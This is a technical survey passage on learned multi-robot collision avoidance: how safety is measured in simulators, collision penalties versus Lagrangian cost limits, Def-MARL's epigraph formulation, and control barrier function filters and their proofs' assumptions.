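The main comparisons in the paper ran on POGEMA, a grid simulator that Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024) describe in *POGEMA*. Under its collision shielding rule, an agent that tries to move into an obstacle or off the map stays where it is. If several agents try to enter the same cell, they all stay put or, in an optional setting, one moves and the others wait. Andreychuk and colleagues name no other simulator for the million-agent run, so the same rule very probably applied there.

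Under that rule, the 99.9% is a reach rate. It shows that nearly all agents arrived within the time limit, but it doesn't measure how often they tried to move into each other. An agent that attempts a collision only loses a time step. As Andreychuk and colleagues point out, the network on which theirs is based uses no central technique for resolving collisions, but a simulator with collision shielding resolves them for the network.

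The result is still impressive as a test of coordination, since a million agents that each see only an 11-by-11 patch of the map could easily have jammed. About a thousand of them failed to arrive, so the paper treats the run as not fully solved. The run did not test avoidance of fixed obstacles, because the map had none.

The shielding rule is a fair model of a warehouse where a traffic system holds each robot until the next cell is free, and a cancelled move there would only delay the robot. Without such a system, every cancelled move is a possible crash. Researchers could make results from shielded simulators much more informative by counting the moves that the simulator cancels.

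### What the scores leave out

All the rates in the table count a light touch and a full-speed crash as the same event. The time-averaged safety rate can even be higher for the crash. Suppose two robots of radius 0.15 m meet head-on in a simulator that lets them pass through each other. They overlap while their centres move 0.6 m relative to each other, which takes 0.15 seconds at a closing speed of 4 m/s and 3 seconds at 0.2 m/s. The slow contact lowers the score 20 times as much, although the fast one has 400 times the energy. A tester can avoid this problem by recording the closing speed at contact.

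Every rate in the table counts a robot as safe whether it passes 1 mm or 50 cm from a pillar. In Hao's experiment, policies trained to keep their distance had safe success rates similar to those of the other policies, but their minimum clearance from the pillars averaged 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm for the others. When the pillars' radius was increased from the 30 mm used in training to 55 mm, safe success was 89.4% for the policies trained to keep their distance and 9.5% for the others.

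Average clearance can be misleading. When the pillars' radius grew by only 5 mm, the safe success of the narrow-margin policies fell to 69.3%, even though their average clearance was almost twice that increase, because some policies and routes passed much closer than the average. The lowest few percent of clearances are therefore more useful than the mean. The smallest value is harder to compare between papers because it tends to shrink as the number of runs grows.

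Distance is also a poor measure of danger without speed. Two robots parked 1 cm apart are in no danger, while two robots 10 cm apart with a closing speed of 2 m/s will touch in 0.05 seconds. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which distinguishes these cases.

A simulator usually checks for contact only when it updates the positions, so it can miss collisions between time steps. In the DGPPO paper, the safety requirement also applies only at those updates, so a policy could meet it exactly and still hit another robot in between. In the arm study, the policy can command the tip to move up to 50 mm per step along each axis, and a pillar in training is 60 mm wide. A straight path that passes 20 mm from the pillar's centre lies inside the pillar for about 45 mm. At 50 mm per step, the tip could be in front of the pillar at one check and behind it at the next, and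 the simulator would record no collision.

Smaller steps reduce the problem. A tester can also calculate the closest approach within each step. If p is the position of one robot relative to another at the start of the step and w is their relative velocity, and both move in straight lines at constant speed, they are closest at time

t* = −(p · w) / ‖w‖²,

or at the start or end of the step if t* falls outside it. The distance at that moment is ‖p + t*w‖. For round robots, this catches every contact that straight-line motion would produce, at very little extra cost.

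Safety scores with the same name can differ in which parts of the robot they cover. Hao checks only whether the tip of the arm is inside a pillar, so an elbow that swept through one would not count as a collision. Round mobile robots avoid this problem, since a single circle covers the whole body.

Researchers usually train several copies of a policy from different random seeds and average the results. In one of Hao's experiments, policies trained with a much larger penalty for contact averaged 18.0% safe success at the largest pillar size, but 2 of the 10 scored 50% or above. An operator installs one policy, so the spread matters as much as the average.

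### What a paper should report

Most of this information is already in the simulator's log, so reporting it would cost researchers little. A paper on this task should give at least:

- **The definition of a collision:** the shapes and distances, which robots and objects count, and how often the simulator checks.
- **The rule after contact:** whether robots pass through each other, bounce, stop or end the episode. If the simulator cancels unsafe moves, the paper should give the number of cancelled moves.
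- **The per-agent safety rate and the number of collision-free episodes**, the latter as a raw count such as 90 of 96, from which a reader can calculate a confidence interval.
- **Arrival and safety together:** how many agents arrived safely, arrived after a collision, stayed safe but did not arrive, or failed at both, along with the number of episodes in which all agents succeeded.
- **Separate counts for contacts with other robots and with fixed obstacles**, with the closing speeds. A controller that mistakes walls for cooperative agents would show up here and might not in a combined rate.
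- **The low end of the clearances**, for example the 1st and 5th percentiles across agents and episodes.
- **The conditions:** team size, area, number of obstacles, episode length, time step, and results for each trained policy as well as the average.

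## How do penalties and cost limits teach robots to avoid collisions?

The simplest way to teach avoidance by reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward when robots collide. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and a size that works in one scene can fail in another. Constrained methods keep the collision penalty out of the reward and set a limit on collisions instead. The algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit.

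### Penalties in the reward

Early work on learned collision avoidance used penalties. In 2017, Chen, Liu, Everett and How published CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), a method for robots that do not communicate. The same team published a "socially aware" version later that year, and Everett, Chen and How extended the approach in 2018. According to the Def-MARL paper by Zhang and colleagues, these methods reduced the reward when a robot came close to an obstacle or a neighbour. Long and colleagues, also in 2018, used a sparse penalty, which applies only when a collision happens. A sparse penalty is harder to learn from because it gives no signal until the robot hits something.

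The reward that Zhang and colleagues wrote for one of their baselines in *GCBF+* shows how the parts fit together. The baseline is InforMARL, a 2023 method by Nayak and colleagues that combines a graph neural network with MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for teams. At each time step an agent receives

R = λ_nom R_nom + λ_goal R_goal + λ_col R_col,

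where the three λ are weights that the designer chooses and the terms are:

- **Following the nominal controller.** R_nom = −½‖u − u_nom‖², where u is the agent's command and u_nom is the nominal controller's. Any swerve costs something.
- **Reaching the goal.** R_goal is 1 at every step when the agent is within 2r of its goal, and 0 otherwise. As before, r is the radius of the circle around each agent.
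- **Avoiding collisions.** If d is the distance between two agents' centres, R_col is 0 when d is above 4r, d/(2r) − 2 when d is between 4r and 2r, and −1 when the agents overlap. A similar term covers obstacles.

With r = 0.05, the collision term is 0 at a distance of 0.20, −0.5 at 0.15 and −1 at 0.10, where the circles touch. It stays at −1 however much the circles overlap.

The goal weight was 0.1 for all five motion models, while the collision weight ranged from 1 to 5. For the double integrator, the collision weight was 2 without obstacles and 5 with them. At a weight of 5, one step of overlap cancels out 50 steps at the goal, and one step at a distance of 0.15 cancels out 25.

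### How the penalty weight changes the best policy

Suppose a robot scores 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point for each second it travels. It can take a 2-second shortcut through traffic with a 10% chance of a collision, take a 6-second detour with a 2% chance, or stand still and score nothing. As in the *GCBF+* simulator, a robot that collides keeps going and still reaches its goal. If the penalty for a collision is w points, the expected score is 8 − 0.1w for the shortcut and 4 − 0.02w for the detour.

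| Penalty w | Shortcut | Detour | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 3.6 | 0 | shortcut |
| 100 | −2 | 2 | 0 | detour |
| 300 | −22 | −2 | 0 | standing still |

The detour is best only for weights between 50 and 200. If heavier traffic raises its collision risk to 6%, its expected score becomes 4 − 0.06w, and the detour is not the best choice at any weight. The robot should then take the shortcut if the weight is below 80 and stay still if it is above 80.

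A large collision penalty can teach a robot to stay put before it has learned to steer, because the policy steers badly early in training and every route is risky. A route with no risk would avoid part of this problem, since taking it would score better than standing still at any penalty weight.

Experiments have shown that a penalty can be too small or too large. In one Def-MARL task, three agents have to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Zhang and colleagues found that the team left one agent behind when the penalty was small, while a large penalty kept the agents safe but made them ignore the goals. In *GCBF+*, InforMARL performed well on the double integrator with collision weights between about 1 and 10. Smaller weights led to more collisions, and with larger ones fewer agents reached their goals.

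Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, object to penalties for a related reason. A penalty competes with the other rewards, so even the policy with the highest total reward may break the safety rule. Du and colleagues set the collision penalty to half the goal reward in their tests. Raising it further made the agents no safer and stopped the reward from converging.

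### Cost limits and the Lagrange multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning uses an expected-cost limit like those in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. If each collision costs 1, the limit d has a direct meaning, such as one collision in fifty runs for d = 0.02. Let J_R be the policy's expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost. The usual method combines them as

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that is never negative. The algorithm changes the policy to increase L, and changes λ by the rule that Zheng and colleagues write as

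λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_C − d)}.

Here η is a step size. λ acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts automatically, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

In the example with light traffic, suppose the limit is 0.02 collisions per run, λ starts at 25 and η is 100. The shortcut is best at first, so each update adds 100 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 8 to λ. After four updates, λ is 57 and the detour is best. The detour's collision rate equals the limit, so λ stays at 57, and the designer did not have to find the range from 50 to 200.

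### Applying a limit to a team

In 2021, Gu and colleagues extended this idea to teams with two algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation). Each agent's cost at a given step depends directly on its own command, but other agents affect its later costs by changing the situation it faces.

In both algorithms, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the earlier updates when calculating its reward. If all agents updated at once, two that nearly collided might each make the full correction.

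For each command an agent tried, MAPPO-Lagrangian estimates a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which are how much more reward and cost the command brought than the policy's average in that situation. The algorithm makes commands with a high A_R − λA_C more likely. It also clips the update, so changing a command's probability by more than a set fraction brings no further gain. Gu and colleagues took five such gradient steps per update, and they acknowledge that this can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly early in training.

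MACPO builds the limit into each update. If Δθ is the change to an agent's network parameters, the algorithm solves

maximise g·Δθ, subject to e + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b give the directions in which reward and cost, respectively, rise fastest, and e is how far the current cost exceeds the limit. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. Because these are approximations, the new policy may still exceed the limit. If it does, the agent takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost.

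MACPO takes more computation than MAPPO-Lagrangian because the size of H grows with the square of the number of parameters. Gu and colleagues describe MACPO's constraints as "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety awareness as "soft". But both methods limit an expected cost, so even MACPO allows collisions if the limit is above zero.

SS-MARL, the method of Du and colleagues, adapts MACPO to robots that see only part of the scene. Robots pass messages to neighbours within range, and several rounds of messages bring in information from farther away. The method also changes the recovery step to handle several limits at once. If a robot exceeds one limit by 2 and another by 1, their weights are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. Limits that the robot already meets get a weight of zero. This weighting prioritises the largest violation, but a step that lowers one cost can raise another that has zero weight.

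Du and colleagues measured cost by counting collisions, and in their main tests they limited the expected cost to 1 per agent over a 100-step episode. They also trained two agents with limits of 1 and 6, and in each case the average cost during training settled near the limit. The agents trained with the lower limit took a longer, safer route. Du and colleagues say these agents could not tolerate a single collision in training, but a limit of 1 on the expected cost allows about one collision per agent per episode. A trained team of nine averaged a cost of 7.00 in testing, which Du and colleagues count as meeting the constraint.

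### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A limit on expected cost lets safe runs offset unsafe ones, so it can favour a risky mixture over a steadier policy. In the example with heavy traffic, the detour scores 4 points with a 6% chance of collision. A robot that takes the shortcut in 60% of runs and stands still in the rest has the same overall chance of collision but averages 4.8 points. Under a limit of 0.06, the mixture is therefore better than the detour, although it sends the robot into the dangerous traffic in most runs.

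Def-MARL instead requires safety at every step. Zhang and colleagues define a function hᵢ of each agent's observation that is positive when the agent is too close to something and negative when it is clear. The policy must satisfy

hᵢ(oᵢ(k)) ≤ 0 for every agent i and every time step k.

The DGPPO paper turns this requirement into a cost limit of zero by assigning a cost of max{0, h} at each step. MAPPO-Lagrangian could then solve the problem in principle, but in practice a limit of zero makes training difficult.

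### Why a limit of zero causes trouble

λ goes down only when the cost falls below the limit. A cost that counts violations can't fall below zero, so if the limit is zero, λ rises after every update with a violation and never comes back down.

If the limit in the light-traffic example is zero, with λ starting at 25 and η at 100, λ reaches 55 after three updates and the detour becomes best. The detour still has a 2% chance of a collision, so λ keeps rising by 2 per update. After another 73 updates it is 201, and standing still becomes best. The cost is now zero, so λ stops rising, but λ can't fall, and the robot stays where it is.

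The algorithm also multiplies the part of the policy update that comes from violations by λ, so when λ is large, a few contacts can change a neural network so much that it loses skills it had already learned. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this caused performance to drop sharply during training or kept training from converging.

A very small step size for λ hides the problem without solving it. The official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a step size of 10⁻⁷, so λ hardly moves from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues noted this, so they tested two starting values. Starting at 1 usually gave good task performance but frequent violations, while starting at 5 gave safer but less effective teams, much as small and large fixed penalties do. A comparison that uses the official step size is therefore largely a test of a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues also raised the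 step size to 3 × 10⁻³, the smallest value at which training did not ignore the safety constraint, but the training curves were then less smooth than Def-MARL's.

### The epigraph form in Def-MARL

Def-MARL avoids the multiplier by setting a limit on how badly the team may do at its task. It then searches for the smallest limit that allows the team to stay safe.

Let J(π) be the task cost of policy π, which rises with the agents' distance from their goals and the effort they use. It does not include collisions. Let h(π) be the worst value of h for any agent at any step, so that h(π) ≤ 0 means that no agent is ever unsafe. The original problem is to minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0. The epigraph form adds a number z, the task budget, and becomes

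minimise z, subject to min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0.

The name comes from the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph. The inner problem, the minimum over π, is to find the policy with the lowest score for a given budget z, where the score is the larger of the safety violation and the overspend. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which that lowest score is zero or less.

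Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, take a detour or stand still. The shortcut has a task cost of J = 2, but the robot hits something, so h = 0.5. The detour has a task cost of 6 and standing still has a task cost of 10. Both are safe, with h = −0.5. The table gives max{h, J − z} for three values of the budget z.

| Budget z | Shortcut | Detour | Standing still | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
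| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.5, so no plan qualifies |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5, so no plan qualifies |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0, so the detour qualifies |

The smallest budget z that works is 6, the task cost of the safe plan with the lowest task cost. Finding it doesn't require anyone to choose the size of a collision penalty. A larger z doesn't make the updates larger, because the formula subtracts z from the task cost rather than multiplying by it.

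Training solves the inner problem for many budgets at once. The algorithm starts each simulated run with a random budget z and gives z to the policy as an extra input. After each step, it subtracts the team's task cost for that step from z, so z is always the remaining budget. When z is small, training mainly lowers the task cost, and when z is large, it mainly lowers the worst violation. Besides the policy, the algorithm trains a central network that predicts the team's future task cost and a local network, Vᵢʰ, that predicts the worst violation agent i will encounter.

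At run time the agents solve the outer problem without the central network:

1. Each agent i takes its local observation and searches for the smallest budget zᵢ at which Vᵢʰ predicts no violation. This is a search over a single number, which standard root-finding methods do quickly.
2. Agents that can communicate share their values and adopt the largest. The agent in the tightest spot needs the largest budget to stay safe, so its value sets the budget for the others.
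3. Each agent feeds its observation and the budget into the policy and carries out the resulting command.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues skipped step 2 and let each agent use its own zᵢ. In a separate check on six tasks with three agents, sharing the values made little difference. To allow for errors in the network's predictions, they also required the predicted value to be at most −0.4 instead of 0. Removing this margin lowered the safety rate on one task from 98.6% to 93.4%.

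### What the theory guarantees

The proofs behind these methods apply to idealised versions of the algorithms.

| Method | Guarantee in theory | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | none about collisions | none |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | the solution meets the limit on expected cost | the algorithm finds the policy and multiplier exactly |
| MACPO and SS-MARL | each new policy meets the limits on expected cost and earns at least as much expected reward | a first policy within the limits, exact advantages in every state, small enough updates |
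| Def-MARL | no violation at any step, at the lowest possible task cost | a safe policy exists, training finds the best policy and exact predictions, connected agents agree on z |

In the Lagrangian method, if a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ can make L as low as we like, so only policies within the limit can be solutions. Training with a finite number of updates can't enforce this exactly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore states that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints, whereas MACPO in theory satisfies its constraints at each iteration.

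MACPO's proof rests on an upper bound on how much an update can raise an agent's cost. Gu and colleagues show that

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (sum of the changes in all agents' policies),

where each policy change is the largest in any state, and ν = 4γ·max|A_C|/(1 − γ)². If an agent keeps the right-hand side below its limit, the true cost must be below it too. At the common discount factor γ = 0.99, however, ν is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage, so updates that satisfy the bound would usually be tiny. The practical algorithm drops this term and limits the average policy change over sampled states. Zheng and colleagues point out that such updates do not guarantee that every run meets the constraint.

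The theorem also assumes that each agent's policy depends on the full state of the team, whereas the robots in this task see only what is in range. Agents in SS-MARL use local observations and messages, but Du and colleagues also define each policy as a function of the full state in their proof. Their theorem therefore doesn't show whether agents with partial views stay within the limit.

For Def-MARL, Zhang and colleagues prove that taking the largest of the agents' budgets gives the same answer as solving the outer problem centrally. The proof assumes that no two budgets lead to the same task cost. The three-plan example breaks this assumption because budgets of 6 and 7 both lead to the detour. A robot that can vary its path continuously may be able to use the extra budget for more clearance, which would make the task costs differ.

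Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee fails when training finds only an approximate solution, as happens with any neural network of useful size. A network that wrongly predicts "no violation" can then lead an agent to choose too small a budget and collide, even when zero violations are required. The framework also leaves out noise, disturbances to the robots' motion and communication delays.

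## How do barrier functions work, and what do their safety proofs cover?

A control barrier function (CBF) limits each command a robot is given, whereas penalties and cost limits depend on how a policy's runs turn out. The CBF's limit gets tighter as the robot approaches danger. If every command stays within that limit, a short proof shows that the robot never collides. Since 2021, researchers have tried to train neural networks that meet the conditions of this proof for whole teams of robots.

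### One robot and a wall

Take a robot of radius r whose centre is at distance d from a wall, and suppose it can change its velocity at once. Let h = d − r, the gap between the robot and the wall, so the robot is safe while h ≥ 0. The CBF condition is

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the robot approaches the wall at speed v, then ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With d = 0.55, r = 0.05 and α = 1, the gap is 0.5 and the speed limit is 0.5 per second. At a gap of 0.1 the limit is 0.1. A robot that always moves at the limit never reaches the wall, because its gap shrinks as 0.5e⁻ᵗ. It is 0.18 after one second and 0.025 after three.

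In general, h is a CBF if, at every state, at least one command within the robot's input limits satisfies the condition. If the region where h ≥ 0 also contains no collisions, a robot that starts there and always uses such commands will not collide.

A controller on a real robot updates its command at intervals, so the condition needs a version for time steps:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a)·h(now).

The number a is the share of the gap that the robot may use up in one step. With a = 0.3, a gap of 0.5 may shrink to 0.35. With a = 1 it may shrink to zero, and with a = 1.2 it may become −0.1, which puts the robot inside the wall. The DGPPO experiments are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found that a = 1.2 gave an unsafe policy and a = 0 an overly cautious one, while the values they tried in between made little difference.

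The same arithmetic may explain why the safety rate in *GCBF+* dropped at α = 100. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimate ḣ from the change in h over one time step of 0.03, so their α corresponds to a = 0.03α. That makes a = 0.03 at their usual α of 1 and a = 3 at α = 100. *GCBF+* attributes the drop to a faster approach combined with input limits, but a = 3 would permit a crossing even without input limits.

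### The safety filter

A CBF tells us which commands are safe but not which one to use. A safety filter takes the command u_nom from a nominal controller and finds the closest safe command by solving

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0 and u within the input limits.

Suppose the nominal controller in the wall example commands a velocity of 0.8 toward the wall and 0.3 along it. The filter reduces the first component to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the robot still moves along the wall as it gets closer. If the nominal controller commands only 0.4 toward the wall, the filter changes nothing. For most robot models, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so the filter's calculation is a quadratic program (QP), which computers can solve quickly enough for real-time control.

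The filter adjusts only the current command, so it can leave a robot stuck. If the goal is directly behind a pillar, the nominal velocity points straight at the pillar, and the smallest safe change is to slow down. The robot creeps toward the pillar and stays in front of it. The proof still holds because it covers only safety, not whether the robot reaches its goal.

With two robots, ḣ depends on both commands. A central computer can solve for the whole team's commands together, or the robots can divide the condition between them. If the gap between two robots is 0.5 and α = 1, the gap may shrink by at most 0.5 per second, so if they split the condition equally, each may approach at up to 0.25 per second. In the hand-designed filters that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, each agent is responsible for half of the condition when avoiding another agent and all of it when avoiding an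 obstacle, much as in ORCA.

### Why the filter can have no solution

A robot with momentum can obey the condition for a long time and then reach a state where no command satisfies it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) traces this to conditions that look only a step or so ahead. Suppose a robot drives at a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and updates its command every 0.1 s, with a = 0.2, so the gap may shrink by at most a fifth per step. The robot covers 0.2 m per step, so the condition doesn't require braking until the gap is 1 m, but the robot needs 2 m to stop. After the next step the gap is 0.8 m and may then shrink by only 0.16 m, which requires a speed of at most 1.6 m/s. One step of braking slows the robot only to 1.9 m/s. The filter has no solution, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s even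 if it brakes fully from then on.

One remedy is to include the braking distance in h. For two robots that can each accelerate or brake at up to u_max, *GCBF+* includes a comparison with the function

h = √(4u_max(‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − 2r)) − w,

where w is the speed at which the robots approach each other. It is zero when both can only just stop in time. With a gap of 1 m and u_max = 1 m/s², this happens at a closing speed of 2 m/s, as in the earlier example of two braking robots. Zhang and colleagues point out that even this function might not be a valid CBF, because the filter can still run out of solutions. The researchers who designed it added a rule that a robot brakes as hard as it can whenever that happens.

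More neighbours make the problem worse, because each one adds a condition that rules out some of the robot's commands. Two conditions that are easy to meet separately may be impossible to meet together. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop may have to turn left to avoid one neighbour and right to avoid another.

### Learning the barrier and the policy together

Finding a valid CBF by hand is hard for a robot with complicated dynamics and many neighbours. In their 2021 method, Qin and colleagues train one neural network to serve as h and another as the policy. Each agent's h depends only on its own state and on the neighbours it observes. The training loss has three terms, one for each condition in the proof:

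- At starting states, the loss is max(0, γ − h), which pushes h above zero.
- At dangerous states, it is max(0, γ + h), which pushes h below zero.
- Wherever h ≥ 0, it is max(0, γ − ḣ − αh), which pushes the networks to satisfy the CBF condition.

The networks have to meet each condition by a margin γ of 0.01. The third term trains both networks, because ḣ depends on the policy's commands as well as on the shape of h. Because ḣ also depends on how the neighbours move, for which there is no formula, the method measures the change in h over one simulated step. A fourth term, with a weight of 0.1, keeps the commands close to those of a nominal controller.

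The learned h also serves as a check at run time. When a command u would violate the third condition, the agent looks for a correction e that minimises

max(0, −ḣ(u + e) − αh) + μ‖e‖².

The search starts at e = 0 and takes small gradient-descent steps until the violation is gone or it reaches its step limit. The constant μ discourages large corrections. In a maze with 1,024 drones, agents used this correction in about 17% of time steps, and it cut the share of time in collision from 2.6% to 0.4%. Some violations remained because the search can stop before finding a sufficient correction and the learned h can be wrong.

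### GCBF+: a barrier for teams of any size

GCBF stands for graph control barrier function. GCBF+ improves on an earlier version in which switching between a nominal controller and a learned one sometimes caused deadlocks.

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods trained h to be positive at every state without a collision. In some of those states the robot is already moving too fast to stop in time, so no valid CBF can be positive there. GCBF+ instead uses the simulated look-ahead described earlier to label safe states, and it labels states already in collision as unsafe. A state that leads to a later collision gets no label, since a better policy might have avoided the collision.

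The usual look-ahead is 32 steps, or 0.96 s. For straight-line motion, this is long enough if the robot can stop from its top speed within that time, because a robot that can't avoid a wall will then hit it before the look-ahead ends. The safety rate fell when the look-ahead was only 4 steps. All agents stayed safe at 64 steps, but training took longer to converge.

GCBF+ also changes what the policy imitates. The 2021 loss trains the policy to stay close to a nominal controller that ignores collisions, so the safety terms and the goal term conflict whenever the direct route is dangerous. GCBF+ instead solves the safety filter for the whole team during training, using the latest version of h, and trains the policy to copy the result. Because the filter's commands are safe, one policy can satisfy both parts of the loss. At run time, each agent runs only its copy of the network, without solving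 an optimisation problem.

The proof relies on h changing continuously over time, so it would fail if a neighbour coming into range made h jump from positive to negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a neighbour at exactly the sensing radius to have no effect on h or its slope. The graph network computes a weighted sum over the neighbours, and in recorded trajectories the learned weights fell toward zero near the sensing radius, even though the loss had no term for this. This is evidence that the network nearly meets the requirement, but the theorem holds only if the requirement is met exactly.

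Under the theorem, a team of any size stays safe if it starts with h ≥ 0 for every agent, h satisfies the CBF condition for every agent in every possible neighbourhood, and h ≥ 0 for all agents implies that none is in collision. Team size doesn't matter because enlarging the team doesn't raise the maximum number of agents that can fit within the sensing radius without touching. With a sensing radius of 0.5 and agents of radius 0.05, area alone limits this number to 121, including the agent itself.

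The theorem requires h to satisfy the condition in every possible neighbourhood. Training uses eight agents, so an agent never has more than seven others in range. In the densest test, with 1,024 agents in a square of side 8, an agent placed at random has about 12 others in range on average. The theorem would cover that test if h satisfied the condition in such crowds, but this can't be checked in the training runs because they contain no crowds of that size.

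### DGPPO: a barrier from the worst future moment

The 2021 method and GCBF+ both need the robots' equations of motion and a nominal controller that reaches the goal, but DGPPO needs neither. It starts with any fixed policy and uses H, the smallest clearance the agent will have if it follows that policy from now on. If H is negative, the policy will lead to a collision.

Zhang and colleagues prove that H is a valid barrier function in discrete time. The main idea is that the smallest clearance from the next step onward can't be less than the smallest clearance from now onward, because it covers the same moments except the current one. So H(next) ≥ H(now) if the agent follows the policy. When H(now) ≥ 0 and a is between 0 and 1, this implies H(next) ≥ (1 − a)·H(now), which is the barrier condition.

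H accounts for braking without anyone working out a formula. If a robot's policy is to brake at 1 m/s² and the gap to a wall is 2.5 m, then H is 2 m at a speed of 1 m/s and 0.5 m at 2 m/s. These values can be computed with a simulator even if nobody knows its equations.

Training alternates between running the current policy without randomness and running it with some randomness. The algorithm uses the first run to train a network to predict H from what the agent observes, and the second to compare the commands the policy tried. Among commands that meet the barrier condition, it raises the probability of those with a lower task cost. Where commands violate the condition, it ignores the task cost and reduces the violation. The weight on violations doubles halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through. The run without randomness doubles the amount of simulation, but safety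 and task performance both got worse when Zhang and colleagues left it out.

The theorem holds for any policy, including one that crashes from every starting point. For that policy, H is negative everywhere, so the safe region is empty and the guarantee covers no starting points. How useful the barrier is therefore depends on how well the policy already avoids collisions.

Extending the result to teams requires the further assumption that an agent can calculate H from its local observation. But the smallest future clearance may depend on an agent that is still out of range. Two identical observations can then have different values of H, and no network can predict both correctly. DGPPO also has no run-time filter to correct the policy's command if it violates the condition.

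### Conflicts among three or more robots

A barrier function for each pair of robots doesn't guarantee safety for the whole team. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated air taxis that must fly at 30 m/s or faster and so can't stop in the air. Two taxis on a collision course passed each other safely when both used a safety filter. When a third joined them, each pair could still have avoided a collision if the other taxi hadn't been there, but the taxis came closer than the safety distance even though all three were taking evasive action. Researchers call such a state a "leaky corner".

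The safe states for two taxis can be calculated exactly. Their relative state has five numbers, and the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics card. For three taxis, the relative state has nine numbers, so a grid with 50 points per number would grow from about 300 million points to about 2 quadrillion.

Choi and colleagues therefore try to prevent these encounters. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which no action by a neighbour can force a robot inside the safety distance. For small drones with a safety distance of 0.5 m, the conflict range is 1 m. They prove that a robot can stay safe if every neighbour can still avoid it and at most one is within the conflict range. The robot cooperates with that neighbour, and the others can keep clear whatever the two do.

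The controller has three layers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs a command, and during training it is penalized when more than one neighbour is inside the conflict range and approaching. A second module selects the neighbour with the smallest barrier value, the most urgent danger. A safety filter then corrects the command with respect to that neighbour alone. The filter is off for the first half of training because it would discourage exploration. Once it is on, the safety distance grows gradually to its full value.

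The proof covers one robot's surroundings and does not rule out interference between its neighbours' manoeuvres. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee is limited to pairs and that the general case remains an open problem. If robot A's most urgent neighbour is B but B's is C, B plans its correction with C and may not make the correction that A's plan depends on. The method's safety condition also covers only other agents, so a fixed obstacle would need its own barrier, which could conflict with the others.

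### Filters that always keep a solution

A filter is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. Xu and colleagues designed a filter with this property for cars that share a road. It relies on a backup manoeuvre, in which every car brakes as hard as it can while steering along its own route. The filter works as follows:

1. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per time step.
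2. It predicts where it and the cars around it would come to rest if they all started the backup manoeuvre now, and calculates the smallest clearance B along the way.
3. It looks for the command closest to the learned policy's choice such that, if the backup manoeuvre began one step later, the smallest clearance would still be at least (1 − λ)B. Here λ plays the same role as a.
4. It checks the result exactly. If the check fails and a few repairs don't help, the car starts the backup manoeuvre.

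The proof is similar to the one for H in DGPPO. If B ≥ 0 now, the backup manoeuvre keeps every clearance at B or more, so its first command always satisfies the condition. The filter therefore has at least one solution, and any solution it chooses leaves B ≥ 0 at the next step, when the same argument applies. DGPPO trains a network to predict the smallest clearance, whereas this filter calculates it from the equations of motion. The proof holds for any learned policy, and the policy affects only how often the filter intervenes.

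The robot in the earlier example drives at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². When the gap is 2.5 m, full braking would stop it 0.5 m from the wall, so B = 0.5 m. With λ = 0.2, B must be at least 0.4 m after the next step. Keeping its speed would reduce B to 0.3 m, so the robot has to brake at about half strength. The earlier condition, which used only the current gap, would have let it continue at 2 m/s for another 1.5 m.

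The prediction only has to extend until everything is at rest. For a car at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s², that takes 26 steps of 0.1 s.

Each car alone is responsible for staying away from the edges of its lane, while two cars share responsibility for avoiding each other. Splitting the allowed loss of clearance equally between them is exact in continuous time, but not over a whole time step, because rectangular cars turn as they move. Xu and colleagues fix a separating line in advance and limit how far each car may move toward it. The car approaching the other gets the larger share of this movement, because a car driving away doesn't need it.

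This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The cars must follow the equations of motion exactly, they must start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and all of them must cooperate over a radio link without delays or losses. The guarantee also applies only at the moments when the controller updates. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between updates, while the required clearance between cars is 10 cm. The backup manoeuvre works only for vehicles that can stop, which rules out the air taxis of Choi and colleagues.

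A filter that corrects every mistake during training can also keep the policy from learning to avoid them. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed the command. Many different commands can lead to the same corrected one, and without the penalty the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### Meeting the condition at every state

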